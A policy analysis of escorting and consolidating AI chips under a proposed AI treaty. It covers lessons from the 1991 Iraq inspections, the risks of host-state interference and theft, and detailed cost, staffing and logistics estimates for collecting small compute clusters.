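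**Rewards for whistleblowers** raise r and may overcome the reluctance to report a colleague. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the culprits had already worried supervisors or colleagues, but their organisations ignored the signs. However, rewards also attract false reports. Two colleagues could stage a bribe offer and split a $500,000 reward. A rival government might encourage its observer to invent an accusation against the host, which resembles the collusion between principals and supervisors that Tirole also discusses. The inspectorate should therefore pay the full reward only when a recount or other physical evidence supports the claim, but it should protect honest whistleblowers even when their suspicions are wrong.

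Separate reporting lines are probably the best value of the five measures, since they cost little more than extra radios and help against both the host state and thieves. Random assignment is nearly as good, provided the host has already accepted everyone on the list.

### The trucks at Fallujah

Even honest observers can do little if the host state drives the cargo away, as Iraq did in June 1991, a few months after losing the Gulf War. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and open it to inspection. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes the search for Iraq's hidden equipment from the perspective of a former member of the IAEA team responsible for the inspections.

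Just after the first inspectors left in May, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near their main nuclear research centre. These were magnets for calutrons, which use electromagnetic fields to enrich uranium. A second team went to find them. On 23 June Iraq refused to let the team into the military site that held the equipment. After protests at the highest level, it allowed a visit three days later, but the equipment was gone.

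Kay, who led this second team, blamed the IAEA's practice of giving Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of where inspectors wanted to go. On 28 June he told his Iraqi escorts only that the team was heading "toward" a base it already knew. The inspectors then turned off at another military base, near Fallujah. The commander would not let them search it but let them climb a water tower inside the fence. Within about two minutes they saw heavy trucks leaving through a back exit.

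Some of the inspectors raced round the base and photographed the convoy. Kay remembered more than 85 vehicles, while Thorne puts the number at nearly a hundred. Many loads were only partly covered because the crews had left in a hurry. Iraqi soldiers fired into the air and tried to seize the cameras, according to a statement by Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN commission, in *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (US government Wireless File, 1991). Kay called Ekeus by satellite telephone during the confrontation because Ekeus's commission answered directly to the Security Council.

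The inspectors could not stop the trucks, but their photographs made Iraq's denials much harder to believe. The Council condemned Iraq the same day and sent Ekeus and the head of the IAEA to Baghdad. Iraq promised immediate access to sites and the right to stop and inspect moving vehicles, according to a United Nations chronology. On 7 July, with other states threatening tougher sanctions, Iraq handed over a list of its enrichment equipment, with locations. It also admitted to having nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. Inspectors later supervised the destruction of the calutron equipment, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM*.

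Photographing the convoy quickly was very important. Several days after the confrontation, inspectors examined a truck from the convoy and found nothing suspicious, according to a photo caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*. Without the pictures taken on the road, Iraq could have cited such trucks as evidence that the convoy was harmless.

Photographs of a chip convoy would reveal less than photographs of calutron magnets, which are enormous and have few other uses. A crate of AI servers looks much like a crate of office computers. Besides photographs, observers would need the count made before departure.

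Iraq did not keep its promise of access. In August 1991 a new resolution demanded access to vehicles as well as buildings, and told Iraq to stop moving or hiding equipment, according to the United Nations. The following month Iraqi forces held another inspection team in a Baghdad car park for days because the inspectors had found documents about the weapons programme. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says the Council's responses grew more timid over the years as its members became divided. Treaty states should therefore agree on their responses before the first convoy leaves, when none of them knows whose convoy will lead to a dispute.

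### Responses to interference

| What the host does | Possible response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delays the convoy | Observers must report after a fixed time, and inspectors recount the chips after a long stop | Breakdowns and storms also cause delays |
| Sends the observers away | The site keeps the chips switched off until a recount | The chips may never reach the site |
| Stages a theft | Inspectors recount what is left, and the host gives up other chips until it recovers the missing ones | Outsiders may not be able to distinguish it from a real theft |
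| Seizes the chips openly | Other states suspend chip deliveries, demand a challenge inspection and impose sanctions | They may not agree to act |

Delay is the easiest form of interference to excuse, because a host state can delay a shipment to gain bargaining power, as Libya did when it held back its uranium in 2009, but so can a flat tyre. If the rules set time limits, nobody has to prove the host's motive. For example, observers might report any stop of more than 30 minutes, and the inspectorate might inform all parties after four hours.

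Mandatory reporting also protects the observers. If they could choose whether to report, the host could use favours or threats to keep them quiet. Tirole expects organisations to adopt impersonal rules for much the same reason, since a supervisor with no discretion has less to offer in return for a bribe. The observers' radios could send their position every ten minutes, and a missed transmission would count as an alarm.

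The limits should not be too strict, because people stop responding to constant alarms. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12 and reached a building full of weapons-grade uranium. A new detection system there had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, according to Bunn and Sagan, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. If 2% of 10,000 chip convoys stopped for more than four hours, a four-hour limit would give the inspectorate 200 cases to examine, which seems manageable, while a ten-minute limit would flag nearly every rest stop.

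After a long stop out of the observers' sight, an intact seal is not enough to show that nobody tampered with the chips. Bunn and Sagan cite a study in which researchers could defeat all 120 types of seal they examined, in about five minutes on average, without the usual checks revealing it. The inspectors should therefore open the crates, count the chips and test some of them.

A staged theft is much harder to expose, because the host's police write the report. Statistics can help reveal staging only if a state does it repeatedly. Suppose that genuine thieves rob one convoy in 1,000 and that a state sends 500. The state would have a 39% chance of suffering at least one real theft, so a single report would not show that the theft was staged. The chance of four or more real thefts is below 0.2%, so four reports would be suspicious. But a state may need to stage only one theft, since a single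 truck with 200 H100s carries more than 12 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

The treaty could reduce the benefit by making the host switch off an equal number of its other chips until it finds the missing ones. This would be hard on a state that had suffered a real robbery, but it would also give that state a strong reason to guard its convoys. The rule might still not deter a government that wanted to train a prohibited AI model, because 200 secret chips could be worth more to it than 200 monitored ones.

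Suspending transfers is useful only if the other side wants them to continue, as Russia did when Ukraine stopped the warhead trains in 1992. If a state is reluctant to consolidate its chips, other states should instead suspend deliveries of new chips to it and station inspectors wherever its uncollected chips are. The suspension would hurt most states, but a state that makes enough chips of its own could ignore it.

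In a challenge inspection, inspectors can search the place where observers last saw the chips, or where intelligence agencies think they went. The MIRI draft gives the host up to 24 hours to open a site. Iraq moved magnets weighing many tonnes within that time, and a truck averaging 75 km/h could be 1,800 km away. Searching vehicles that leave the site, which the draft allows, is therefore at least as important as searching the buildings.

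### Why escorts can expose a seizure but seldom prevent it

Since foreign escorts cannot hold off the host's army, they can affect its decision only by making it more likely that other states will find out. Let G be what the host gains by seizing the chips, S the cost that other states would impose if they knew, and e the probability that they find out. Seizure pays when

G > eS.

Suppose seizing a shipment is worth $100 million to the host state, and other states would impose penalties costing it $150 million if they found out. With a 50% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $75 million, so the host still gains by seizing the shipment. If observers raise that chance to 95%, the expected cost rises to about $143 million, which is more than the seizure is worth. But if the penalties would cost the host only $80 million, even certain exposure would not deter it.

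After its defeat in 1991, Iraq was already under sanctions and faced serious consequences for interfering with weapons inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* lists such interference among the violations that preceded American air strikes in January 1993. The United States and China would have much less to fear from interfering. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions and other standard forms of pressure to bring reluctant states into their agreement, but few countries could afford to put severe sanctions on either of its two leading members. The main deterrent for each would be the other's response, including the threat to leave the treaty and resume its own AI development.

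Exposing a seizure promptly is useful even when it does not deter the host, because a state needs time to use the chips it has taken. The MIRI paper estimates that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the prohibited scale of training. If a state seized a convoy carrying 512 H100s, it could reach that scale in roughly 23 days, assuming it could install the chips immediately and run them equally efficiently. The draft's deadlines for explaining a suspected violation would use up five or six of those days, leaving other states a little over two weeks to act. If they did not learn of the seizure until the load had been missing for two weeks, they would have only three or four days left after waiting for an explanation.

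The parties can also make the cargo less useful to whoever seizes it. Bunn and Sagan report that the United States has urged countries to ship plutonium and highly enriched uranium in forms that need chemical processing before anyone could use them in a bomb. A chip convoy could carry servers without their network switches and power supplies, which would travel on a different day. This would require more journeys, and a state with a good supply of spare parts might be delayed by only a few days.

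## What escorting the world's AI chips would require and cost

Consolidation would leave the largest data centres in place, so the escorts would mainly collect small clusters. No treaty exists yet, so nobody has had to budget for this. The total cost can still be roughly estimated from the number of chips, the sizes of the clusters and the cost of one pickup.

### How many chips there are

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) counts about 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running by then, since operators may need three to six months to install new chips. A treaty would also have to track the uninstalled chips, since they count towards the MIRI draft's limit.

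These totals are estimates from company accounts, analysts and news reports, and most of their 90% ranges span a factor of about two, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit numbers. This rarely changes a chip's speed relative to an H100, because most chips, including the H100, run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

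Epoch AI calculated that the total capacity of the stock had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Its newer estimate, from October 2026, is that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. If sales grew 2.5 times in 2026, they would add 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million. If the stock itself grew 3.3 times, it would reach 66 million. The 2025 figure is a firmer starting point, but the stock would be much larger if a treaty were signed at the end of 2026.

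### Servers, racks and tonnes

Newer chips do more work, so fewer are needed for the same computing power. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 per TPU, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An NVL72 rack holds 18 servers with four GPUs each, according to *AI Load Dynamics* (2025). If each of those GPUs is also equivalent to 2.5 H100s, one rack is equivalent to 180.

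The weights in the next table assume 170 kg for a crated eight-chip server and 1.5 tonnes for a crated rack.

| Capacity | If all of it is eight-chip H100 servers | If all of it is NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100-equivalents | 2.5 million servers, 425,000 tonnes | 111,000 racks, 167,000 tonnes |
| 1 million H100-equivalents | 125,000 servers, 21,000 tonnes | 5,600 racks, 8,300 tonnes |

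Small clusters probably contain more of the older servers, so the heavier estimate suits them better. Even so, floor space limits a truckload more than weight does. A truck with 25 crated servers, one to a pallet, has a nearly full floor but carries only about four tonnes.

### Why most chips can stay where they are

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors could therefore reach most of the capacity by dealing with five companies. Ownership is only a rough guide to which chips can stay in place, since a large company may also have small sites.

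Data on individual sites supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that 86 data centres held 44% of global capacity in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the sites the group tracks held 46% by 3 December, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1,475,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

Some of the other 54% is in large clusters. Epoch AI warns that it misses many data centres under 100 megawatts, which it calls "smaller". But 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart, so a 100-megawatt site could hold more than 80,000, eight times the number at which the MIRI timetable lets chips stay in place.

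The small clusters are the hardest to see in the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of capacity to "Other" owners and does not fully break down who they are. This group probably includes universities, start-ups and ordinary companies with a few servers each, and these are the owners the escorts would visit.

### Estimating the share in small clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) contains the best public data on cluster sizes, covering about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Scher and colleagues fitted a Pareto distribution to the data to show how quickly authorities could find most of the world's chips. In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters larger than *x* is proportional to 1/*x*ᵃ. When *a* is low, a few giant clusters hold most of the capacity, and small clusters hold more of it as *a* rises.

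If the smallest cluster has 16 H100-equivalents and the largest has M, the share of capacity in clusters between 16 and 1,000 is

(1,000ᵇ − 16ᵇ) ÷ (Mᵇ − 16ᵇ), where b = 1 − a.

At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a reasonable value for M. The table applies the formula to a stock of 20 million, with four assumed values of a.

| Assumed a | Share in clusters of 16 to 1,000 | Capacity to move | Average cluster | Number of clusters |
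|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9% | 790,000 | 126 | 6,200 |
| 0.55 | 5.2% | 1.0 million | 118 | 8,800 |
| 0.6 | 6.8% | 1.4 million | 111 | 12,400 |
| 0.7 | 11.5% | 2.3 million | 97 | 23,800 |

The share is very sensitive to a, and the data provide little evidence of its value for small clusters. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10% to 20% of global capacity. They included a system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. In March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100-equivalents, twice the size of the largest cluster that must move under the MIRI timetable. Companies may also announce only their biggest systems. Using the curve for clusters of 50 or 100 chips therefore relies on the unchecked assumption that small clusters follow the same pattern as large ones.

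A base case of 1 million H100-equivalents in clusters averaging 100 is close to the row for a = 0.55, but it is a round number in the middle of a wide range. A proper survey of small clusters should be the first measurement a treaty body pays for, and governments could start with manufacturers' sales records.

### The cost of 10,000 pickups

Dividing the capacity to be moved by the average cluster size gives 1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000 pickups. Crews would have to make 83 of them a day to finish in 120 days, or 14 a day to finish in two years. If nobody gave notice before the treaty took effect, the 14-day notice period would raise the rate for the 120-day schedule to 94 a day.

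The total cost is then

pickups × (crew × days × day rate + vehicles + observers' travel) + fixed costs.

Each pickup takes three days in the base case: one to count and pack the servers, one to drive, and one to count them again and travel on. An average cluster has 12 or 13 eight-chip servers and fits on one truck. At 15 minutes per server, one pair of observers can check the cluster in a little over three hours.

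Three levels of protection are worth comparing:

- **Tracked commercial carriage** uses two drivers and two packing technicians. Nobody guards or observes the truck, and inspectors count the chips only when they arrive.
- **Police escort with observers** adds four police officers in two cars, one observer from a rival state, one from the inspectorate, and an official of the host state who drives them.
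- **A convoy on the OST model** replaces the drivers and police with 12 specially trained federal agents. The technicians, observers and official stay the same.

Only OST's costs come from a published budget. NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $587 million for secure transportation. Excluding the cost of the new trailer, which chips do not need, this is about $773,000 for each of OST's 506 jobs, or $3,500 per working day at 220 days a year. The rate includes vehicles, training and the control centre. It probably understates the cost of an agent on the road, since some of the 506 jobs are in offices.

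All other amounts in the table are assumptions. OST spends about $1,300 per job per working day on staff and travel alone, so the assumed $1,000 a day for police officers and observers is plausible but not generous.

| | Tracked commercial carriage | Police escort with observers | Convoy on the OST model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per pickup | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| Average day rate | $600 | $1,000 | $2,765 |
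| Crew cost for three days | $7,200 | $33,000 | $141,000 |
| Vehicles not included in the day rate | $2,800 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Observers' travel | None | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Cost per pickup | $10,000 | $41,000 | $145,000 |
| Cost of 10,000 pickups | $100 million | $410 million | $1.45 billion |
| Fixed costs | $20 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| Total | $120 million | $510 million | $1.95 billion |
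| Share of cargo value | 0.4% | 1.7% | 6.5% |

The fixed costs cover a control centre, radios, seals, reusable crates and training. For the OST model, they also cover an academy and the first vehicles. The cargo would be worth $30 billion if every chip were an H100 at its 2025 price. Many chips would be older and worth less, so the cost of the escort would be a larger share of the cargo's value.

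The police option would cost slightly more than OST's whole budget for 2026, and the OST model would cost more than four times as much. Moving from police escorts to OST-style convoys would add $1.44 billion, which ordinary theft does not justify. The extra spending would pay for itself only if it saved another 4.8% of the cargo from thieves. That much cargo would be worth about twice the value of all the cargo thefts that CargoNet recorded in the United States and Canada in 2025.

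Moving from commercial carriage to police and observers costs $390 million, or 1.3% of the cargo's value, and theft alone probably wouldn't justify that either. The reason to pay for it is that other states need a witness. It would make sense to use police and observers for most pickups and stronger guards for the few that carry several million dollars' worth of the newest chips.

### Why the number of sites matters more than the number of chips

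If the same 10,000 clusters held 200 H100s each instead of 100, the crews would move twice as many chips, but each load would still fit on one truck. Counting would take about three hours longer at each end, and the total cost would hardly change. If the original 1 million H100s were in clusters of 50, there would be 20,000 pickups and the cost of the police option would rise to $920 million.

| Change to the police option | Pickups | Total cost |
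|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10,000 | $510 million |
| Clusters average 200, with the same total capacity | 5,000 | $305 million |
| Clusters average 50, with the same total capacity | 20,000 | $920 million |
| Each pickup takes five days instead of three | 10,000 | $730 million |
| The day rate is $1,500 | 10,000 | $675 million |
| The Pareto exponent is 0.7 | 23,800 | $1.1 billion |
| The stock is 53 million, with 5% in small clusters | 26,500 | $1.2 billion |

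The last row may be too pessimistic. The five companies that own most of the AI chips have been increasing their share, so small clusters have probably grown more slowly than the total.

The rule weakens once a cluster fills more than one truck. With an exponent of 0.55, about one pickup in six would need more than one truck, so the base case somewhat underestimates the cost. The bigger exception is clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, for which the MIRI timetable does not specify whether chips must move. The same curve puts about 700 clusters in this range, with 2.2 million H100-equivalents in total. Moving them would add only 7% to the number of sites but about 11,000 truckloads.

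Five trucks could share one escort. If each convoy had 30 people working for five days and cost $176,000 in total, moving these clusters would add roughly $390 million. Monitoring them in place would be better wherever the building is secure, since 700 sites is about as many as the IAEA already monitors (over 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues).

The treaty's lower limit also affects the cost, because many clusters are just above it. About 35% of the pickups would be for clusters of 16 to 32 H100-equivalents, which hold only 7% of the capacity to be moved. Raising the limit to 32 would avoid about 3,500 pickups and save about $145 million. But it would leave roughly 67,000 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and the largest unmonitored cluster would need one year instead of two to reach the prohibited scale of training. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit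 may instead have to fall to eight, which would add about 5,200 pickups.

### Finding enough people

A crew that works 220 days a year has about 72 working days in a 120-day period, enough for 24 pickups of three days each. Collecting 10,000 clusters in that time would take about 420 crews. Over two years, 68 crews could do the same work.

| Staff needed | In 120 days | In two years |
|---|---|---|
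| Observers | 840 | 140 |
| Packing technicians | 840 | 140 |
| Police officers, for the police option | 1,700 | 270 |
| Federal agents, for the OST model | 5,000 | 820 |

Five thousand agents would be about ten times OST's workforce and more than twice the number of guards at all of NNSA's laboratories and plants combined (just over 2,200). By contrast, many countries could find 1,700 police officers, although borrowing them for four months would leave gaps elsewhere.

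Observers are scarcer because nobody does this job yet. They need to recognise server models, check chips, apply seals and keep records that a hostile government will challenge. They would also be very unevenly distributed. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the United States has about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. If pickups followed the same pattern and each crew included one observer from the rival power, China would need to send about 315 observers to the United States during a 120-day campaign, and the United States about 60 to China. Small clusters are probably spread more evenly than large ones, but the United States would probably still admit many more foreign observers than it sends.

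The MIRI timetable reduces the peak by taking larger clusters first. About 2,900 of the 10,000 pickups would be from clusters above 100 H100-equivalents, which hold three quarters of the capacity to be moved. Collecting them in the first 120 days would take 24 pickups a day and 240 observers. The remaining 7,100 pickups would then need only 12 a day for the rest of the two years. This is much more realistic than collecting everything at once and secures the more dangerous clusters sooner, but it gives owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

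Scher and colleagues want states to prepare receiving sites and train staff before the treaty takes effect. A few dozen practice pickups from willing universities would be especially useful, since the estimate of three days per pickup is untested and two more days for each would add $220 million.

The simple day rate understates the difficulty of packing. Crews have to disconnect servers without damaging them, label the cables and record how everything fits together, or the owner may wait weeks for a working cluster at the destination. They also have to drain liquid-cooled racks. The manufacturers' technicians know these systems best, but they are busy installing new ones.

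### Space and power at the other end

Escorts could deliver the chips faster than the receiving sites could switch them on. At Scher and Thiergart's ratio of power to chips, 1 million H100s need about 1.2 gigawatts, close to Colossus 2's 1.25 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the buildings, land and utility works for a data centre cost $12 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. New space for the collected chips would therefore cost about $14 billion, 28 times the cost of collecting them under police escort.

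States could avoid some of this expense. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, which would free power and cooling at existing sites. States could also store collected chips in warehouses. Stacked three high, 125,000 pallets would occupy about 50,000 square metres excluding aisles, or a few large warehouses. Inspectors would need access to every crate, so packing them tightly would save space but slow a recount.

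Each day that a chip sits idle also costs its owner about $16, assuming the chip cost $30,000 and is useful for five years. For a million chips, that is $16 million a day, so one idle month would cost almost as much as the whole police-escort programme. A state should therefore collect chips only as fast as the sites can install them, unless it has reason to think that an owner will hide or misuse them.

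The location of the sites also affects how far the escorts have to drive. Under one example in Article V of the MIRI draft, inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Several regional sites would shorten the drives, but too many would defeat the purpose of consolidation.

### Pooling loads and destroying old chips

Combining the 7,100 smallest pickups would save the most money. They average about 33 H100s, or four servers, while a truck can carry 25 servers. One crew could visit six owners in the same region over three days, drive to the consolidation site on the fourth and recount the load on the fifth. At about $66,000 per tour, these pickups would cost $78 million instead of $291 million, bringing the total for the police option down to roughly $300 million.

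With pooling, the truck would be on the road longer and its cargo would become more valuable at each stop, so an attack on the last day would cost more. The crew would have to seal each owner's crates separately and park overnight at a guarded site. These problems are manageable, and pooling seems clearly worthwhile for clusters of two to ten servers in or near the same city.

Regional collection points could save more. Owners would bring their own servers to a police station or military base on an agreed day, and one team of observers would count everything there. But nobody would witness the trip to the collection point. Inspectors could compare each delivery with sales records, but they could not tell whether a missing server had disappeared on the road or never left the owner's building. Collection points therefore suit small owners with simple, well-documented purchases.

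Some chips would not be worth moving and could be destroyed on site instead. Observers and technicians would still have to visit to oversee the destruction, but they would need no truck, guards or recount. If the visit took five people two days and cost $15,000, destroying a cluster of 100 chips would save $26,000, or $260 per chip, compared with a police-escorted pickup. With savings that small, on-site destruction makes sense only for chips that are almost worthless.

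If running the chips required a new building, however, destroying an old chip worth $5,000 would be cheaper than building space for it, which costs about $14,400 per H100. Storing the chip switched off would be cheaper still, and the owner could recover it if the treaty ended. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright or subsidise electricity for owners who move them early. In the United States, the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so the government would have to pay owners for chips it destroyed.

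### The chips still coming out of the factories

Collecting existing clusters is a temporary job, but factories keep producing chips. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in one quarter of 2026 had twice the computing capacity of all the clusters in the base case. Inspectors would have to track these chips too. Manufacturers often deliver chips to a server maker first, so the same chip may make several guarded trips.

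Escorting the final journey alone would be a large operation. If 33 million H100-equivalents left the server makers each year in racks of 180, they would fill about 183,000 racks. With ten racks per truck and five trucks per convoy, moving them would take about 3,700 convoys a year, or ten a day. Assuming each convoy cost $100,000 with police and observers, the total would be about $370 million a year, excluding flights and earlier journeys.

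Each of these convoys would carry far more than a typical pickup from a small cluster. Epoch AI puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt, or about $22,000 per H100-equivalent for a site like Colossus 2. At that price, a convoy of 50 racks would be worth roughly $200 million, and even a $300,000 escort would add only 0.15% to the cost. Guards trained to OST's standard would be more useful on these convoys than on a pickup of four old servers from a university.

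Escorts for new chips are also easier to organise, because the chips travel from a few factories to a few very large data centres. Inspectors could work permanently at both ends, and the same crews could make the journey many times, varying their timing and routes. However, the number of trips could grow quickly. If sales rose another 2.5-fold in a year and the racks stayed the same, ten convoys a day would become 25. The draft lets its governing council limit annual chip production, and a shortage of trained observers might be one reason to do so.
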